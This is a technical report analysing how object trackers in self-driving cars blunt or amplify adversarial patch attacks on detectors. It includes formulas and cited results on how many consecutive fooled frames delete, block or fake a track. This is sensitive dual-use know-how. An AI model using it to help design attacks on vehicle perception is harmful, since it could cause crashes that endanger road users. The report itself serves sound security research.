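# Why Per-Frame Attack Success on Detectors Overstates Harm to Object Tracking

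## How a tracker turns per-frame detections into objects

An object detector is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes one image and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "car" or "stop sign" and a confidence score. An object tracker links the detector's boxes from successive video frames into tracks. A track records one object's identity, position, velocity and label over time. Self-driving cars use tracks for planning because they have to predict where the car in front is going, and a single box in one image doesn't give its velocity.

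An adversarial attack on a detector is a deliberate change to the scene, often a printed patch on the object, that makes the detector err. A hiding attack makes the detector miss a real object, and an appearing attack makes it report an object that is not there. Researchers mostly score both by the per-frame success rate, the share of video frames in which the attack fools the detector about the target object. If a patched stop sign is in view for 100 frames and the detector misses it in 70, the rate is 70%.

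An attack with a high per-frame success rate can have no effect on the vehicle. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) took the most effective published hiding attacks on stop signs, printed the patched signs at full size and filmed them from 45 meters down to 4. They measured how often each detector missed the sign at each distance, then had a driving simulator drop the sign from a simulated car's detections at those rates. The car ran a standard tracker, the planner from Baidu Apollo (an open-source driving system) and ordinary speed and steering controllers. The best-scoring attack, against the detector YOLOv2, had a per-frame success rate of 71.2%. Wang and colleagues report that none of the five attacks made the car cross the stop line in ten runs at each of 25, 30 and 35 mph. They attribute this to the car already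 tracking the sign when it reached the distance at which it had to brake, and to the attacks hiding the sign in too few frames there to erase the track.

The 71.2% is an unweighted average over nine distance bands, and in the five bands beyond 20 meters YOLOv2 never detected the sign even without a patch. Scoring an unpatched sign the same way, from the detection rates in the paper, gives 66%, so most of the 71.2% reflects the detector's short range. The simulator also dropped detections at random, so it could not reproduce any clustering of missed detections in the real footage.

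In *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019) reproduced a patch attack that erases a target car from the detector's output, using 20 driving clips at 30 frames a second. Their tracker deleted a track only after 60 missed frames. Attacks that erased the car for fewer than 60 consecutive frames separated it from its track in at most about 25% of cases, even though the detector missed the car in every attacked frame.

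### One cycle of tracking by detection

Driving systems mostly use tracking by detection, which *ControlLoc* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes as running the detector on every frame and then linking the results. SORT, a pedestrian tracker from *Simple Online and Realtime Tracking* (Bewley, Ge and colleagues, 2016), is a small, well-documented example that uses only the position and size of boxes. It repeats the same four steps for each new frame.

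The tracker first predicts where each existing object should be in the current frame. SORT stores the center of each box, its area, its aspect ratio, and the rates at which the center and area are changing. It assumes constant velocity, so a car whose box is centered at pixel 400 and moves 5 pixels a frame gets a predicted position of 405. A new track starts with zero velocity and a large uncertainty about that value.

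The tracker then matches new detections to predicted boxes, a step called association. It usually compares boxes by intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the predicted box is 100 pixels wide and 80 tall, and the detector reports a box of the same size 10 pixels to the right, the shared area is 90 × 80 = 7,200 and the combined area is 110 × 80 = 8,800, which gives an IoU of 0.82. The box around a car one lane over, which shares no area with the predicted box, has an IoU of 0. A standard procedure called the Hungarian algorithm then picks the set of pairs with the highest total IoU, and the tracker rejects any pair below a minimum IoU.

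Because of this matching step, an error by the detector is not always an error for the tracker. A detection that matches a track counts as a hit for that track. A patch that shifts the box by a few pixels may count as a success in a per-frame score and still produce a hit. A box that lands far from the track's predicted position counts as a miss for that track and may start a new one.

For matched pairs the tracker then updates its estimate with a Kalman filter, a method for blending a prediction with a noisy measurement. In one dimension the rule is

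new estimate = prediction + K × (detection − prediction)

where K lies between 0 and 1. Engineers tune K indirectly, through a setting for how noisy they expect the detector to be. With a low noise setting the estimate moves almost all the way to the new detection; with a high one it stays near the prediction. If no detection matches, SORT keeps the prediction uncorrected. Continuing on predicted motion alone is called coasting.

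### The rule for creating and deleting tracks

The last step decides which tracks exist. Two thresholds govern it. The confirmation threshold H is the number of consecutive detections that a new track needs before the tracker reports it. The deletion threshold R is the number of consecutive frames without a matched detection after which the tracker deletes a track. Wang and colleagues, Jia and colleagues and Ma and colleagues all describe driving trackers in these terms. Written out with the states a track passes through:

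```
for each new frame:
    predict every live track one frame forward
    match detections to predicted boxes

    for each matched track:
        update its estimate with the detection
        hits = hits + 1
        misses = 0
        if state is coasting:                 state = confirmed
        if state is tentative and hits >= H:  state = confirmed

    for each unmatched track:
        if state is tentative:
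            state = deleted
        else:
            misses = misses + 1
            state = coasting
            if misses >= R:  state = deleted

    for each unmatched detection:
        create a track: state = tentative, hits = 1, misses = 0
```

The rest of this report follows the pseudocode's convention. H consecutive hits confirm a track, a single miss deletes a tentative track, and R consecutive misses delete a confirmed one. Implementations differ slightly. The version of SORT in the survey *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) also counts lost frames and deletes a track when the count reaches the threshold, but it has no tentative state. Some other trackers delete one frame later, when the count exceeds the threshold.

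Suppose H = 4 and R = 6, and a car comes into view in frame 1. The tracker confirms it in frame 4. The detector misses the car in frames 10 to 14, so the track coasts for five frames and resumes in frame 15 with the same identity. The detector then misses frames 20 to 25, and the sixth miss deletes the track. A detection in frame 26 starts a new track with a new identity, which is confirmed in frame 29. The detector missed the car 11 times, but only the second run of misses left it without a confirmed track, for 4 frames (25 to 28). Under the same settings, an attack that suppresses the detection in five of every six frames, a per-frame success rate of 83%, never deletes the track.

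Engineers added these counts to handle detectors' frequent mistakes, not to defend against attackers. The best detector that Bewley and colleagues tried had 49.5% recall and 77.5% precision on their validation videos, so it missed about half the pedestrians in a typical frame, and more than one in five of its boxes was false. H filters out false alarms, which tend to vanish after a frame or two, and R bridges ordinary misses. Misses are common even without an attack. In the study by Wang and colleagues, YOLOv2 detected an unpatched stop sign in only 71.3% of frames between 10 and 15 meters.

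A larger minimum hit count H delays the report of real objects, and a larger maximum age R keeps tracks alive after their objects have gone. Benbarka, Schröder and Zell (2021) write in *Score refinement for confidence-based 3D multi-object tracking* that the minimum hit count lowers false positives but raises false negatives, while the maximum age gives robustness to missed detections and occlusion but raises false positives. In SORT, Bewley and colleagues set R to 1, so a track ends on its first miss. Their reasons were that constant velocity predicts real motion poorly and that recovering an object after a gap was outside their aims. On a public pedestrian benchmark, SORT had 1,001 identity switches (cases where a real object's track identity changes). The tracker in *Temporal Dynamic Appearance Modeling for Online Multi-Person Tracking* (2015), which sets both thresholds to 5 frames, had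 464 with nearly the same overall accuracy. The comparison is loose because that tracker also matches people by appearance.

### What values real trackers use

Attack papers most often quote H = 6 and R = 60 at 30 frames a second. Jia and colleagues took these values from Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2018), who set H to 0.2 times the frame rate and R to twice the frame rate in *Online Multi-Object Tracking with Dual Matching Attention Networks*. Zhu and colleagues chose those multiples by their score on the training videos of MOT16, a benchmark of mostly pedestrian scenes, and not for a driving system. *Online Multi-Object Tracking Using CNN-based Single Object Tracker with Spatial-Temporal Attention Mechanism* (2017) uses the same multiples, but its R counts frames in which the target is "untracked", and its tracker also follows each target by appearance, so a missed detection need not start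 the count. Jia and colleagues applied the values to a tracker that relies on detections alone, so the earlier work supports their choice less directly than the citation suggests.

Jia and colleagues themselves say that deployed systems usually have smaller thresholds, and the settings that Wang and colleagues attribute to Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI, another open-source driving system, support this. Wang and colleagues attribute a third setting, 4 and 40, to a research tracker. The rule from Zhu and colleagues gives these values at 20 frames a second, the camera rate that Wang and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper.

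Shipped software varies more widely. In an earlier build of the documentation for the Autoware Foundation's *multi_object_tracker*, a track needs 3 measurements to count as confident, for every class of object, and has a lifetime of 1.0 second. A camera tracker that ROS (Robot Operating System) documents under *Struct ObjectTrackerProperties* has a birth threshold of 3 consecutive frames and removes a lost track after 120 frames.

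| Tracker | H in frames (seconds) | R in frames (seconds) | Frame rate for the conversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule from Zhu and colleagues, as Jia and colleagues apply it | 6 (0.20) | 60 (2.0) | 30 |
| Research tracker in Wang and colleagues | 4 (0.20) | 40 (2.0) | 20 |
| Baidu Apollo, per Wang and colleagues | 4 (0.20) | 6 (0.30) | 20 |
| Autoware.AI, per Wang and colleagues | 3 (0.15) | 5 (0.25) | 20 |
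| Autoware *multi_object_tracker*, earlier build | 3 (0.30) | 10 (1.0) | 10 |
| SORT, Bewley and colleagues | probation of unstated length | 1 (0.03) | 30 |
| *Temporal Dynamic Appearance Modeling* | 5 (0.17) | 5 (0.17) | 30 |
| ROS camera tracker | 3 (0.10) | 120 (4.0) | 30 |

The times in seconds are calculated from frame counts and frame rates, except for Autoware, which gives its lifetime in seconds. Its 10 frames assume ten detections a second, the package's default rate for publishing tracks. Only the first row's source ties a frame rate to the thresholds. The Apollo figures come from a 2022 citation, and the project may have changed them since.

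In the table, H is between 0.1 and 0.3 seconds wherever the source gives a number, while R ranges from a single frame to four seconds. How far a per-frame score overstates the harm of a hiding attack therefore depends heavily on which R one assumes, and the 60-frame figure is near the top of the range. When Wang and colleagues reran one of the original attacks at 35 mph with gentle braking, the car ran the sign in 20% of runs with the Apollo thresholds and in 50% with the Autoware.AI thresholds.

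### Older and softer versions of the rule

Radar engineers have long used a more forgiving test, the M-of-N rule, which confirms a track once M of the last N scans contain a matching detection. The consecutive rule is the special case in which M and N both equal H. If the detector's record for a new object is hit, miss, hit, hit, miss, a 3-of-5 rule confirms the track, but a rule that requires three hits in a row does not. The difference matters to attackers who want to keep a new object from ever getting a track, because one well-timed miss restarts the count under the consecutive rule.

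The consecutive version may also be a poor choice for ordinary driving. Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues compared four strategies in simulated traffic, where some vehicles shared their detections, in *Analyzing Track Management Strategies for Multi Object Tracking*. Consecutive counting did worst. On a sparse highway with a quarter of vehicles sharing, its average precision (a combined measure of false and missed objects) reached at most 9%, against about 16% for a plain count of detections and 24.7% for a method based on confidence. All the scores were low, partly because many objects stayed hidden behind others, so the ranking is more informative than the sizes of the gaps.

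Benbarka and colleagues proposed the confidence method, objecting that counting treats a detection with a score of 0.95 the same as a doubtful one. Each track has a confidence value that falls by a fixed amount every frame and rises when a detection matches. The track is active while the value stays above a threshold. With the settings that Gamerdinger and colleagues found best (a decay of 0.075 and a threshold of 0.7), a track at 0.95 goes inactive on its fourth straight miss and a track at 0.75 on its first, so the system has no single R. An attack that lowers the detector's scores without hiding any object can therefore reduce the number of consecutive misses it later needs to make the track inactive.

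Autoware seems to be moving the same way. The Autoware Foundation's newer documentation keeps the 1.0-second lifetime but no longer lists a confirmation count, and by default the package does not publish tentative, lower-confidence objects. A developer's note from August 2025, which the code-analysis site CodeScene reproduces, describes each track's probability of existence as decaying with a half-life of 0.5 seconds. At that rate, a track with no detections for the full 1.0 second would end with a quarter of its starting probability.

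Some trackers also ignore certain missed detections. In MathWorks' *Multi-Object Tracker*, a component for engineering simulations, the user can list the tracks that the sensors should currently be able to detect. Missed detections do not count against tracks that are not on the list.

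## How many missed frames delete an established track

A hiding attack must cause R missed detections in a row to delete a confirmed track. Most attack papers report a per-frame success rate p but not the length of runs of consecutive misses, so readers have to work out what p implies about the length of these runs.

The calculation is easiest when frames are independent, meaning that the detector misses the object in each frame with probability p, regardless of what happened in earlier frames. This case has exact formulas and gives a baseline for judging the runs of missed frames that researchers have measured. Real misses tend to come in blocks, which changes the results.

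### The average wait for R misses in a row

Let E(R) be the average number of frames until the detector has missed the object R times in a row. A run of R starts as a run of R − 1, which takes E(R − 1) frames on average, followed by one more frame. With probability p the detector misses again and the run is complete. With probability 1 − p it finds the object, the count drops to zero, and the attack faces another E(R) frames on average. So

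E(R) = E(R − 1) + 1 + (1 − p) × E(R)

which rearranges to

E(R) = (E(R − 1) + 1) / p

Starting from E(0) = 0, this gives E(1) = 1/p, E(2) = 1/p + 1/p², and so on. The sum of the series is

E(R) = (1 − p^R) / ((1 − p) × p^R)

At p = 0.9, the average waits for R = 1 to 6 are 1.1, 2.3, 3.7, 5.2, 6.9 and 8.8 frames. A tracker with R = 6 loses the object after about 9 frames on average, or 0.3 seconds at 30 frames a second. Adding one frame to R multiplies the wait by a little more than 1/p, so the wait grows exponentially. The average is 226 frames (7.5 seconds) for R = 30 and 5,555 frames (just over three minutes) for R = 60.

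| Per-frame success rate p | R = 6 | R = 10 | R = 30 | R = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 126 | 2,046 | over 2 billion | over 10^18 |
| 0.70 | 25 | 115 | about 148,000 | over 6 billion |
| 0.90 | 9 | 19 | 226 | 5,555 |
| 0.95 | 7 | 13 | 73 | 414 |
| 0.98 | 6 | 11 | 42 | 118 |

Each entry is the average number of frames before the track is deleted. With R = 6, an attack that succeeds on at least 70% of frames deletes the track within a second on average at 30 frames a second, so the difference between a 70% attack and a 98% attack hardly matters. With R = 60, a 70% attack practically never deletes the track, and a 98% attack takes about four seconds.

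### The chance of deletion within one encounter

A camera sees a given stop sign or car for a limited time, so an average wait of three minutes mostly means that the attack fails. The more useful number is F(n), the probability that a run of R misses has occurred somewhere in the first n frames:

```
F(n) = 0                                                   for n < R
F(n) = p^R                                                 for n = R
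F(n) = F(n-1) + (1 - F(n-R-1)) × (1-p) × p^R               for n > R
```

The last line adds the chance that the first complete run ends exactly at frame n. This happens when the detector misses the object in the last R frames, found it in the frame just before them, and had no earlier run of R misses.

The chance that an attack with 90% per-frame success (p = 0.9) deletes a track depends on R. Suppose the object is in view for 60 frames, or two seconds at 30 frames a second. With R = 30, the chance of a long enough run of misses in the first 30 frames is 0.9^30, or 4.24%. Each frame from 31 to 60 adds 0.1 × 4.24%, because a run that first reaches 30 misses there must follow a detected frame, and fewer than 30 frames come before that detection. The total is 17%. With R = 60, the attack must succeed in every frame, and the chance of that is 0.9^60, or about 0.2%. With R = 6, the chance of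 deletion is 53% after six frames, 85% after 12 and 99.7% after 30. By frame 60, the track's chance of surviving is about five in a million.

Causing a crash can take more consecutive misses than deleting a track. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) works through a safety case for a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The tracker loses the vehicle after 9 consecutive misses, and 5 more in a row lead to a crash. At p = 0.9, it takes 16 frames on average to get 9 misses in a row and 34 to get 14.

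The formulas also predict a benefit from higher frame rates that is probably much too large. Suppose an engineer wants tracks to survive two seconds without a detection. At 10 frames a second, R = 20, and a 90% attack needs about 7 seconds on average to delete the track. At 30 frames a second, R = 60, and the same attack needs three minutes. The formulas treat misses as independent, so every extra frame is a new chance for the detector to find the object. But two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart look almost the same, so the extra frames help the detector less than the formulas assume.

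### Which frames count as misses

The p in these formulas is the chance that a frame adds one to the track's miss count. Published success rates often measure something slightly different. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (2026) reports the share of attacked frames in which the detector misses all the pedestrians. It excludes frames in which the detector found nobody even without the attack, and frames for which the attack had no earlier, empty view of the scene to paste over the person.

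A tracker processes every frame, including those the score excludes. If the detector would have missed the pedestrian even without the attack, the tracker still counts a miss, which lengthens the run of misses. If the attack had nothing to paste, the detector will usually find the pedestrian, and that one detection ends the run. Which effect is larger depends on the video.

Trackers also differ in what they accept as a detection. *TrackShield* (2026) describes how ByteTrack, one of the trackers that Ma and colleagues attacked, sorts detections into three bands by confidence score and discards the lowest. Boxes in the middle band can keep an existing track going but cannot start a new one, because a low score often comes from blur or partial occlusion.

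An attack that only lowers the score may therefore fool the detector by the usual standard and still give the tracker a hit. *AdvSerial* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents clothing designed to hide pedestrians from elevated roadside cameras. In its physical tests, mean detection confidence fell from 84.30% to 39.38%. If a tracker's middle band ran from 10% to 60%, a box at 39% would still keep the track alive. Suppose an attack succeeds in 90% of frames but leaves such a box in a third of those successes. The tracker then misses the object in only 60% of frames, and the average wait for R = 6 rises from 9 frames to 51.

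### Erased boxes against displaced boxes

Jia and colleagues directly tested how many consecutive frames an attack must succeed on, and compared two methods of attack. They randomly sampled 100 clips from Berkeley Deep Drive, a public collection of driving video, and picked 20 of them by hand. In ten, the target was a car parked at the roadside, and the attacker wanted its track to drift into the lane. In the other ten, the target was a car driving ahead, and the attacker wanted its track to drift off the road. Jia and colleagues changed the pixels of a small patch on the back of the target car in the recorded video, without printing a physical patch.

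Jia and colleagues used YOLOv3, a fast detector common in real-time systems, and a tracker much like the one described in the previous section. They ran the tracker with R = 60 and H = 6, and again with R = 5 and H = 2.

The experiment compared the erasing attack, which an earlier team had tried on real cars, with a new attack that erases the true box and puts a similar one slightly to the side. The new box is close enough for the tracker to match it to the existing track, which gives the track a false velocity. An attack counted as successful if, once it stopped, the detector's box for the car no longer matched any existing track.

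Erasing the box worked reliably only after R consecutive frames, at both settings. The success rate of up to 25% with fewer frames comes from tracks that lost their object without being deleted. If the camera car turns while the tracker is predicting the target's position without detections, the target's next detected box may not overlap the predicted box enough to match, and the detection starts a new track before the old one is deleted. The 25% therefore depends on how much the camera cars turned in these clips, and would presumably be lower on a straight highway and higher in a city with many corners. It also represents only about five of the 20 clips.

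Displacing the box succeeded after two or three frames on average, and nearly always after three. One frame was enough in 50% of cases when the Kalman filter's noise setting was 0.1, and in 30% when it was 0.01. Cars at the roadside needed fewer frames than cars driving ahead. Jia and colleagues explain that a parked car already appears to be moving away from the camera car's path, so a push toward the lane leaves a bigger mismatch with its real motion when the attack ends.

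The choice between R = 60 and R = 5 made little difference to the displacing attack, which works without the tracker deleting anything. A large R prolongs the harm, because the diverted track survives for up to R frames after the attack ends. At R = 60 and 30 frames a second, the tracker could report a nonexistent car for up to two seconds. An attack that displaced the box in three frames of a ten-second encounter and did nothing else would have a per-frame success rate of 1%.

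The erasing results apply only to an attack that succeeds in the stated number of consecutive frames, and the experiment doesn't show how often a printed patch could do so for 60 frames. For the displacing attack, even three consecutive frames may be harder than it sounds. Ma and colleagues reran the method on 20 Berkeley clips with Baidu Apollo's tracker and four detectors. It succeeded in 24.8% of cases on three of the detectors and in 8.3% on the fourth, YOLOX.

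Ma and colleagues trace the failures to how the method balances removing the car's true box against creating a false one. With little weight on creating the false box, the true box just disappeared, which makes this an erasing attack. With a lot of weight on it, the true box stayed or several boxes appeared. Ma and colleagues were presenting a rival method, so they had no particular reason to tune the old one well, but they did try three weights and three noise settings.

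Their own method succeeded in 98.1% of cases across four detectors, four trackers and two datasets, and successful attacks took 2.8 frames on average. The two studies therefore agree that about three displaced frames are enough, but differ on how easily the older method can produce them.

### Does an attack need a 98% success rate?

Jia and colleagues write that an attack on detection alone needs a success rate above 98% to affect tracking, "a requirement that no existing attack technique can satisfy". The threshold comes from 59/60, or 98.3%.

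The ratio 59/60 is the share of frames in which an attack succeeds if it fools the detector in all but one of 60 frames, not a probability. With R = 60, that one detection is enough to keep the track alive. To exceed this rate within a 60-frame window, the attack must fool the detector in every frame. Elsewhere in the same paper, Jia and colleagues say that even a 98% success rate is not enough.

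The claim also fails when R = 60 and frames are independent, because a 98% success rate is not enough in a short encounter and is more than an attack needs in a longer one. An attack that succeeds on each frame with probability 98.3% succeeds on 60 in a row only 36% of the time. It would need 98.9% for an even chance of 60 in a row, and 99.9% for a 95% chance. If the object stays in view for 120 frames, the 98.3% attack deletes the track 73% of the time. Over 300 frames, or ten seconds, an attack with a rate of only 95% has an even chance of deleting it.

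The 2019 preprint says that an attack has to fool at least R consecutive frames "to guarantee success". With R = 60, a more charitable reading of 59/60 is that it is the per-frame success rate above which an attack on a long video is guaranteed to delete the track. If the detector finds the object exactly once every 60 frames, the attack succeeds on 59 of every 60 frames but never deletes the track. If it succeeds on any larger share of a long video, at least one run of misses must reach 60 frames, however the misses are arranged. In general, the threshold is (R − 1)/R.

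Suppose a tracker deletes a track after 60 consecutive missed frames. In an encounter of 300 frames, an attack that succeeds in 60 consecutive frames and fails in the rest has a success rate of 20% and deletes the track. An attack that succeeds in 295 frames, with the five detections evenly spaced, has a rate of 98.3% but doesn't delete the track, because no run of misses reaches 60 frames. For rates between 20% and 98.3%, the per-frame success rate alone doesn't determine whether the track was deleted.

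The 98% claim also depends on R = 60, whereas the open-source driving stacks in the earlier table use 5 or 6. The ratio falls to 5/6, or 83%, with R = 6 and to 80% with R = 5. Jia and colleagues also tested R = 5, where their erasing attack needed only 5 consecutive frames, but the 98% appears in the abstract without the condition that R = 60.

In one cited road test, an attack reached a 72% success rate with a car driving at 30 km/h. If each frame independently has a 72% chance of a miss, the average wait for 5 misses in a row is 15 frames, or half a second at 30 frames per second. The average wait for 60 in a row is about 1.3 billion frames, or 500 days of continuous video. The claim that no existing attack could affect tracking was therefore fair for the tracker that needs 60 misses, but quite possibly false for the one that needs 5. These figures are not predictions, because the road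 test's misses were probably not spread evenly over the drive.

In later work, Ma and colleagues repeat the number, writing that an attack on detection alone needs "at least a 98% success rate across 60 consecutive frames". Taken literally, that means succeeding in 59 frames and failing in one, in which case the track survives. They then test their own attack on Baidu Apollo's tracker, for which Wang and colleagues give R = 6. An attack that only erases boxes has to succeed in R frames in a row, unless a turn in the road happens to help it, and R has to be looked up for each tracker.

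### How engineers can choose R

Jia and colleagues say that R depends on the detector's accuracy and the frame rate. Zhu and colleagues tuned R to a tracking score. A more direct method is to run the detector on ordinary video, measure how long it loses objects that are present, and set R longer than nearly all of those gaps.

If ordinary misses were independent, the miss rate alone would determine how long runs of misses last. When the detector misses an object in a share m of frames, a run of misses that has started would last at least R frames with probability m^(R − 1). At the 28.7% miss rate that Wang and colleagues measured for YOLOv2 on an unpatched stop sign 10 to 15 meters away, fewer than 1% of miss runs would last 5 frames or more. The formula for the average wait also applies to accidental misses, with m in place of p. The tracker would delete the sign's track by mistake about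 once in 719 frames with R = 5 (24 seconds of video at 30 frames a second), and about once in 2,500 frames with R = 6. A car passes through that five-meter band in well under a second, so if misses were independent, the small thresholds in the driving stacks would be adequate.

Ordinary misses are not independent, though. *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) argues that the chance of detecting an object depends mainly on lasting features of the object and its surroundings, so a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely. It proposes that the tracker store, for each object, an estimate of whether the detector can currently detect it. Setting R from the miss rate alone will make it too low, because the same share of missed frames comes in fewer, longer runs than if misses were independent.

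Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, present RoboTack, malware that alters a car's camera feed so that the car misjudges where other vehicles and pedestrians are heading. They wanted the attack to pass for ordinary detector noise, so they drove a simulated car by hand for ten minutes, ran YOLOv3 on the images, and counted how many frames in a row the detector lost each pedestrian and vehicle. The lengths of these runs of missed frames followed an exponential distribution, in which short runs are common and long ones increasingly rare.

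Jha and colleagues report that the disturbances caused by RoboTack fall within the 99th percentile of these natural runs. The median attack that made an object vanish lasted 14 frames for pedestrians and 48 for vehicles, or 0.9 and 3.2 seconds at their camera's 15 frames a second. In an exponential distribution, the 99th percentile is 4.6 times the mean. For 48 frames to fall within it, natural runs for vehicles must average at least about 10 frames, and more than half would last 6 frames or longer. A camera tracker with R = 6 would then often lose vehicles in normal driving.

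The most likely explanation is that Jha and colleagues counted a frame as a miss whenever the detected box had an IoU below 60% with the true one. For a box 100 pixels wide, a sideways error of just over 25 pixels is enough. A tracker that accepts looser matches would count many of those frames as hits, so it would record shorter runs of misses than they did. The data also come from one detector tested on ten minutes of simulated streets, about 9,000 frames at that camera rate, and the top 1% of runs may be only a handful of events. The data are good evidence that natural misses come in runs of very different lengths, but weak evidence for any particular value of R.

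The length of natural runs limits stealthy attackers. If R is longer than nearly all natural runs, an attacker who keeps each disturbance within natural lengths cannot delete a track by erasing boxes. If R is shorter than many natural runs, the tracker will lose objects even without an attacker, and engineers will notice and raise R.

In newer work, Huang and colleagues trained adversarial clothing with an added serial-frame loss that rewards long unbroken runs of missed detections. They report a success rate of 89.71% against YOLOv2, and the runs of missed frames had a median of about 11 and a maximum of about 29. If frames were independent, a 90% success rate would give a median run of 7, so these runs look somewhat longer than chance would produce, which was the aim of the training. The comparison is rough because the success rate and the run lengths may not come from the same footage.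 A run of 29 frames would delete the track in every tracker in the earlier table whose R is 10 or less, but not in the trackers that wait 40, 60 or 120 frames.

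## Blocking a new track and creating a false one

The confirmation rule helps an attacker who wants to hide an object that has just come into view, because a single miss restarts the count toward H.

### Hiding an object from first sight

Suppose a hiding attack works in 90% of frames from the moment the object appears, so the detector finds the object in the other 10%. The formula for the average wait applies again, with H in place of R and the 10% detection rate in place of p. For H = 3, the tracker needs 0.999 / (0.9 × 0.001) = 1,110 frames on average to confirm the object, or 37 seconds at 30 frames a second. For H = 6, it needs about 1.1 million frames, or more than ten hours.

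| Share of frames with a detection | H = 3 | H = 4 | H = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,110 | 11,110 | about 1.1 million |
| 30% | 51 | 175 | 1,958 |
| 50% | 14 | 30 | 126 |
| 70% | 6 | 11 | 25 |
| 90% | 4 | 5 | 9 |

Each entry is the average number of frames before the tracker confirms a track. The table applies to both real and false objects because the tracker counts their detections the same way.

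In an encounter of 60 frames, the detector finds the object in about six, but rarely in enough consecutive frames for the tracker to confirm it. The tracker confirms the object in 5% of encounters with H = 3, and in about one in 20,000 with H = 6. The score of 90% therefore doesn't overstate the harm and, if anything, slightly understates it, because in most encounters the tracker never reports the object.

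When an attack starts can matter more than its per-frame success rate. Suppose a tracker has H = 6 and R = 60, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the car in each frame of a 300-frame encounter. If the tracker confirmed the car before the attack began, the track survives all 300 frames in about 96% of encounters. If the attack starts when the car first comes into view, the tracker fails to report the car at all in more than 99.9% of encounters.

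With a small R, the tracker soon deletes an established track and has to confirm a new one. Under the settings that Wang and colleagues give for Baidu Apollo (H = 4, R = 6), the 90% attack deletes an established track after 9 frames on average. The tracker then needs 11,110 frames to confirm a new one, which is over nine minutes at 20 frames a second, so in most encounters it doesn't recover the car. Jia and colleagues estimate that a lost car stays missing for only 200 milliseconds, or six frames, but they assume that the attack has stopped and that the detector finds the car in every frame afterwards.

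Lowering the detector's confidence can also block a new track without deleting an old one, because ByteTrack uses detections with middling scores only to continue existing tracks. The clothing that Huang and colleagues tested could therefore stop the tracker from starting a track for a pedestrian who has just appeared, even if it leaves existing tracks intact.

These waiting times assume that frames are independent. If the six detections in a 60-frame encounter were consecutive, a tracker with H = 6 would confirm the object, and the attack would fail even though its per-frame success rate would still be 90%. Clustering helps an attacker who needs R misses in a row but hurts one who must prevent H hits in a row.

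### When the tracker gets its H hits anyway

An attack works from the moment an object comes into view when the object is already altered and close to the camera. The attack then has to work over only a short range of distances. Examples are a patched car parked just past a bend and a pedestrian in adversarial clothing who steps out from between two vans.

On a straight road, the object starts as a few pixels and grows as the car approaches. If the attack fails at any distance for long enough to give H hits, the tracker creates a track, and the attacker then needs R misses in a row to remove it.

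Wang and colleagues' footage of printed stop signs shows this. One attack hid the sign from the detector YOLOv5 in at least 96% of frames beyond 30 meters, 51.6% between 25 and 30 meters, and only 11.8% between 20 and 25 meters. A car at 25 mph covers those last five meters in nine frames, at 20 frames a second. Because the detector finds the sign in 88.2% of frames at that distance, a tracker with H = 4 has a 92% chance of confirming it in that band alone. This calculation treats frames as independent, as the study's simulator did.

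They then retrained the patch for the distances that matter for braking. The new patch hid the sign in 93.4% of frames between 20 and 25 meters and 47.2% between 15 and 20 meters, but only 4.3% between 10 and 15 meters. By the same arithmetic, a tracker with H = 4 that had not yet confirmed the sign would do so in the 10-to-15-meter band about 99% of the time. The new patch therefore mostly delayed the track, from beyond 20 meters to inside 15.

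Delaying a new track can be enough to cause a collision. Wang and colleagues give braking distances of around 15 meters at 30 mph and 20 meters at 35 mph. A hiding attack therefore only has to keep the tracker from counting to H until the car is too close to stop. Per-frame success averaged over all distances is a poor measure of whether it can do this.

### Creating a false object

An appearing attack needs H false detections in a row to create a false track. At a per-frame success rate of 50% and H = 3, the tracker confirms the false object after 14 frames on average, or just under half a second at 30 frames a second. With H = 6, it takes 126 frames, or about four seconds. In a 60-frame encounter, the attack creates a false track 99% of the time with H = 3 and 37% of the time with H = 6.

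The false boxes also have to land close to where the tracker predicts them. If they jump around the image, each one starts a new tentative track and none reaches H. A picture on a wall or a screen meets this condition easily, because its position in the image changes smoothly as the car moves.

Once the tracker has confirmed the false object, it keeps the track through any gap in detections shorter than R, just as it would for a real object. With the Autoware.AI settings (H = 3, R = 5) and an attack that succeeds in 50% of frames, the false track lasts 62 frames on average before the tracker deletes it after five misses in a row. The tracker then confirms a new one about 14 frames later. Over a long video, it tracks the false object in 82% of frames, though the detector reports it in only 50%. With R = 60, the tracker would almost never delete the false track during the same attack, and would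 keep it for up to 60 frames after the attack stopped.

A weak appearing attack has the opposite result. With the same H = 3 and R = 5, an attack that succeeds in 30% of frames gets a false object into the tracker's output about 24% of the time, and one that succeeds in 10% almost never does. The tracker reduces the attack's effect until the success rate reaches about one third, then amplifies it.

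Jia and colleagues call it "highly difficult" to create a track for a fake object directly, but their 98% figure is for deletion with R = 60. With their H of 6, an appearing attack with a 90% success rate would create a track in 9 frames on average. The tracker is therefore a weak obstacle to such an attack. The hard part is making the detector report an object that isn't there, frame after frame, as the car moves.

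The direction of the error in a per-frame score thus depends on the attacker's goal and on whether a track already exists.

| Attacker's goal | Track at the start | What the attack must do | Per-frame score as a measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hide a real object | Yes | Cause R misses in a row | Too high, by a wide margin if R is large |
| Hide a real object | No | Prevent H hits in a row | About right or too low for strong attacks |
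| Create a false object | No | Cause H false detections in a row | Too high for weak attacks, too low for strong ones |
| Keep a false object alive | Yes, a false one | Avoid R misses in a row | Too low |

The third column is exact for any tracker that counts consecutive frames, but the last column describes only a tendency. In the first row, for example, a 90% attack on a tracker with R = 5 deletes the track in about 7 frames, so the per-frame score does not overstate the harm in that case.

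### How briefly a production car must see a false object

Manufacturers don't usually publish their H, but researchers can show a car a false object for a set time and see whether it reacts. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) did this in *Phantom of the ADAS* with two commercial driver-assistance systems (ADASs), the Tesla Model X in two hardware generations and the Mobileye 630, a windshield camera that warns the driver but doesn't control the car. The false objects, which they call phantoms, were ordinary pictures of road signs or pedestrians, either projected or shown on a digital billboard. Detectors readily recognize the objects in such pictures, so the tests come close to measuring the effect of duration alone.

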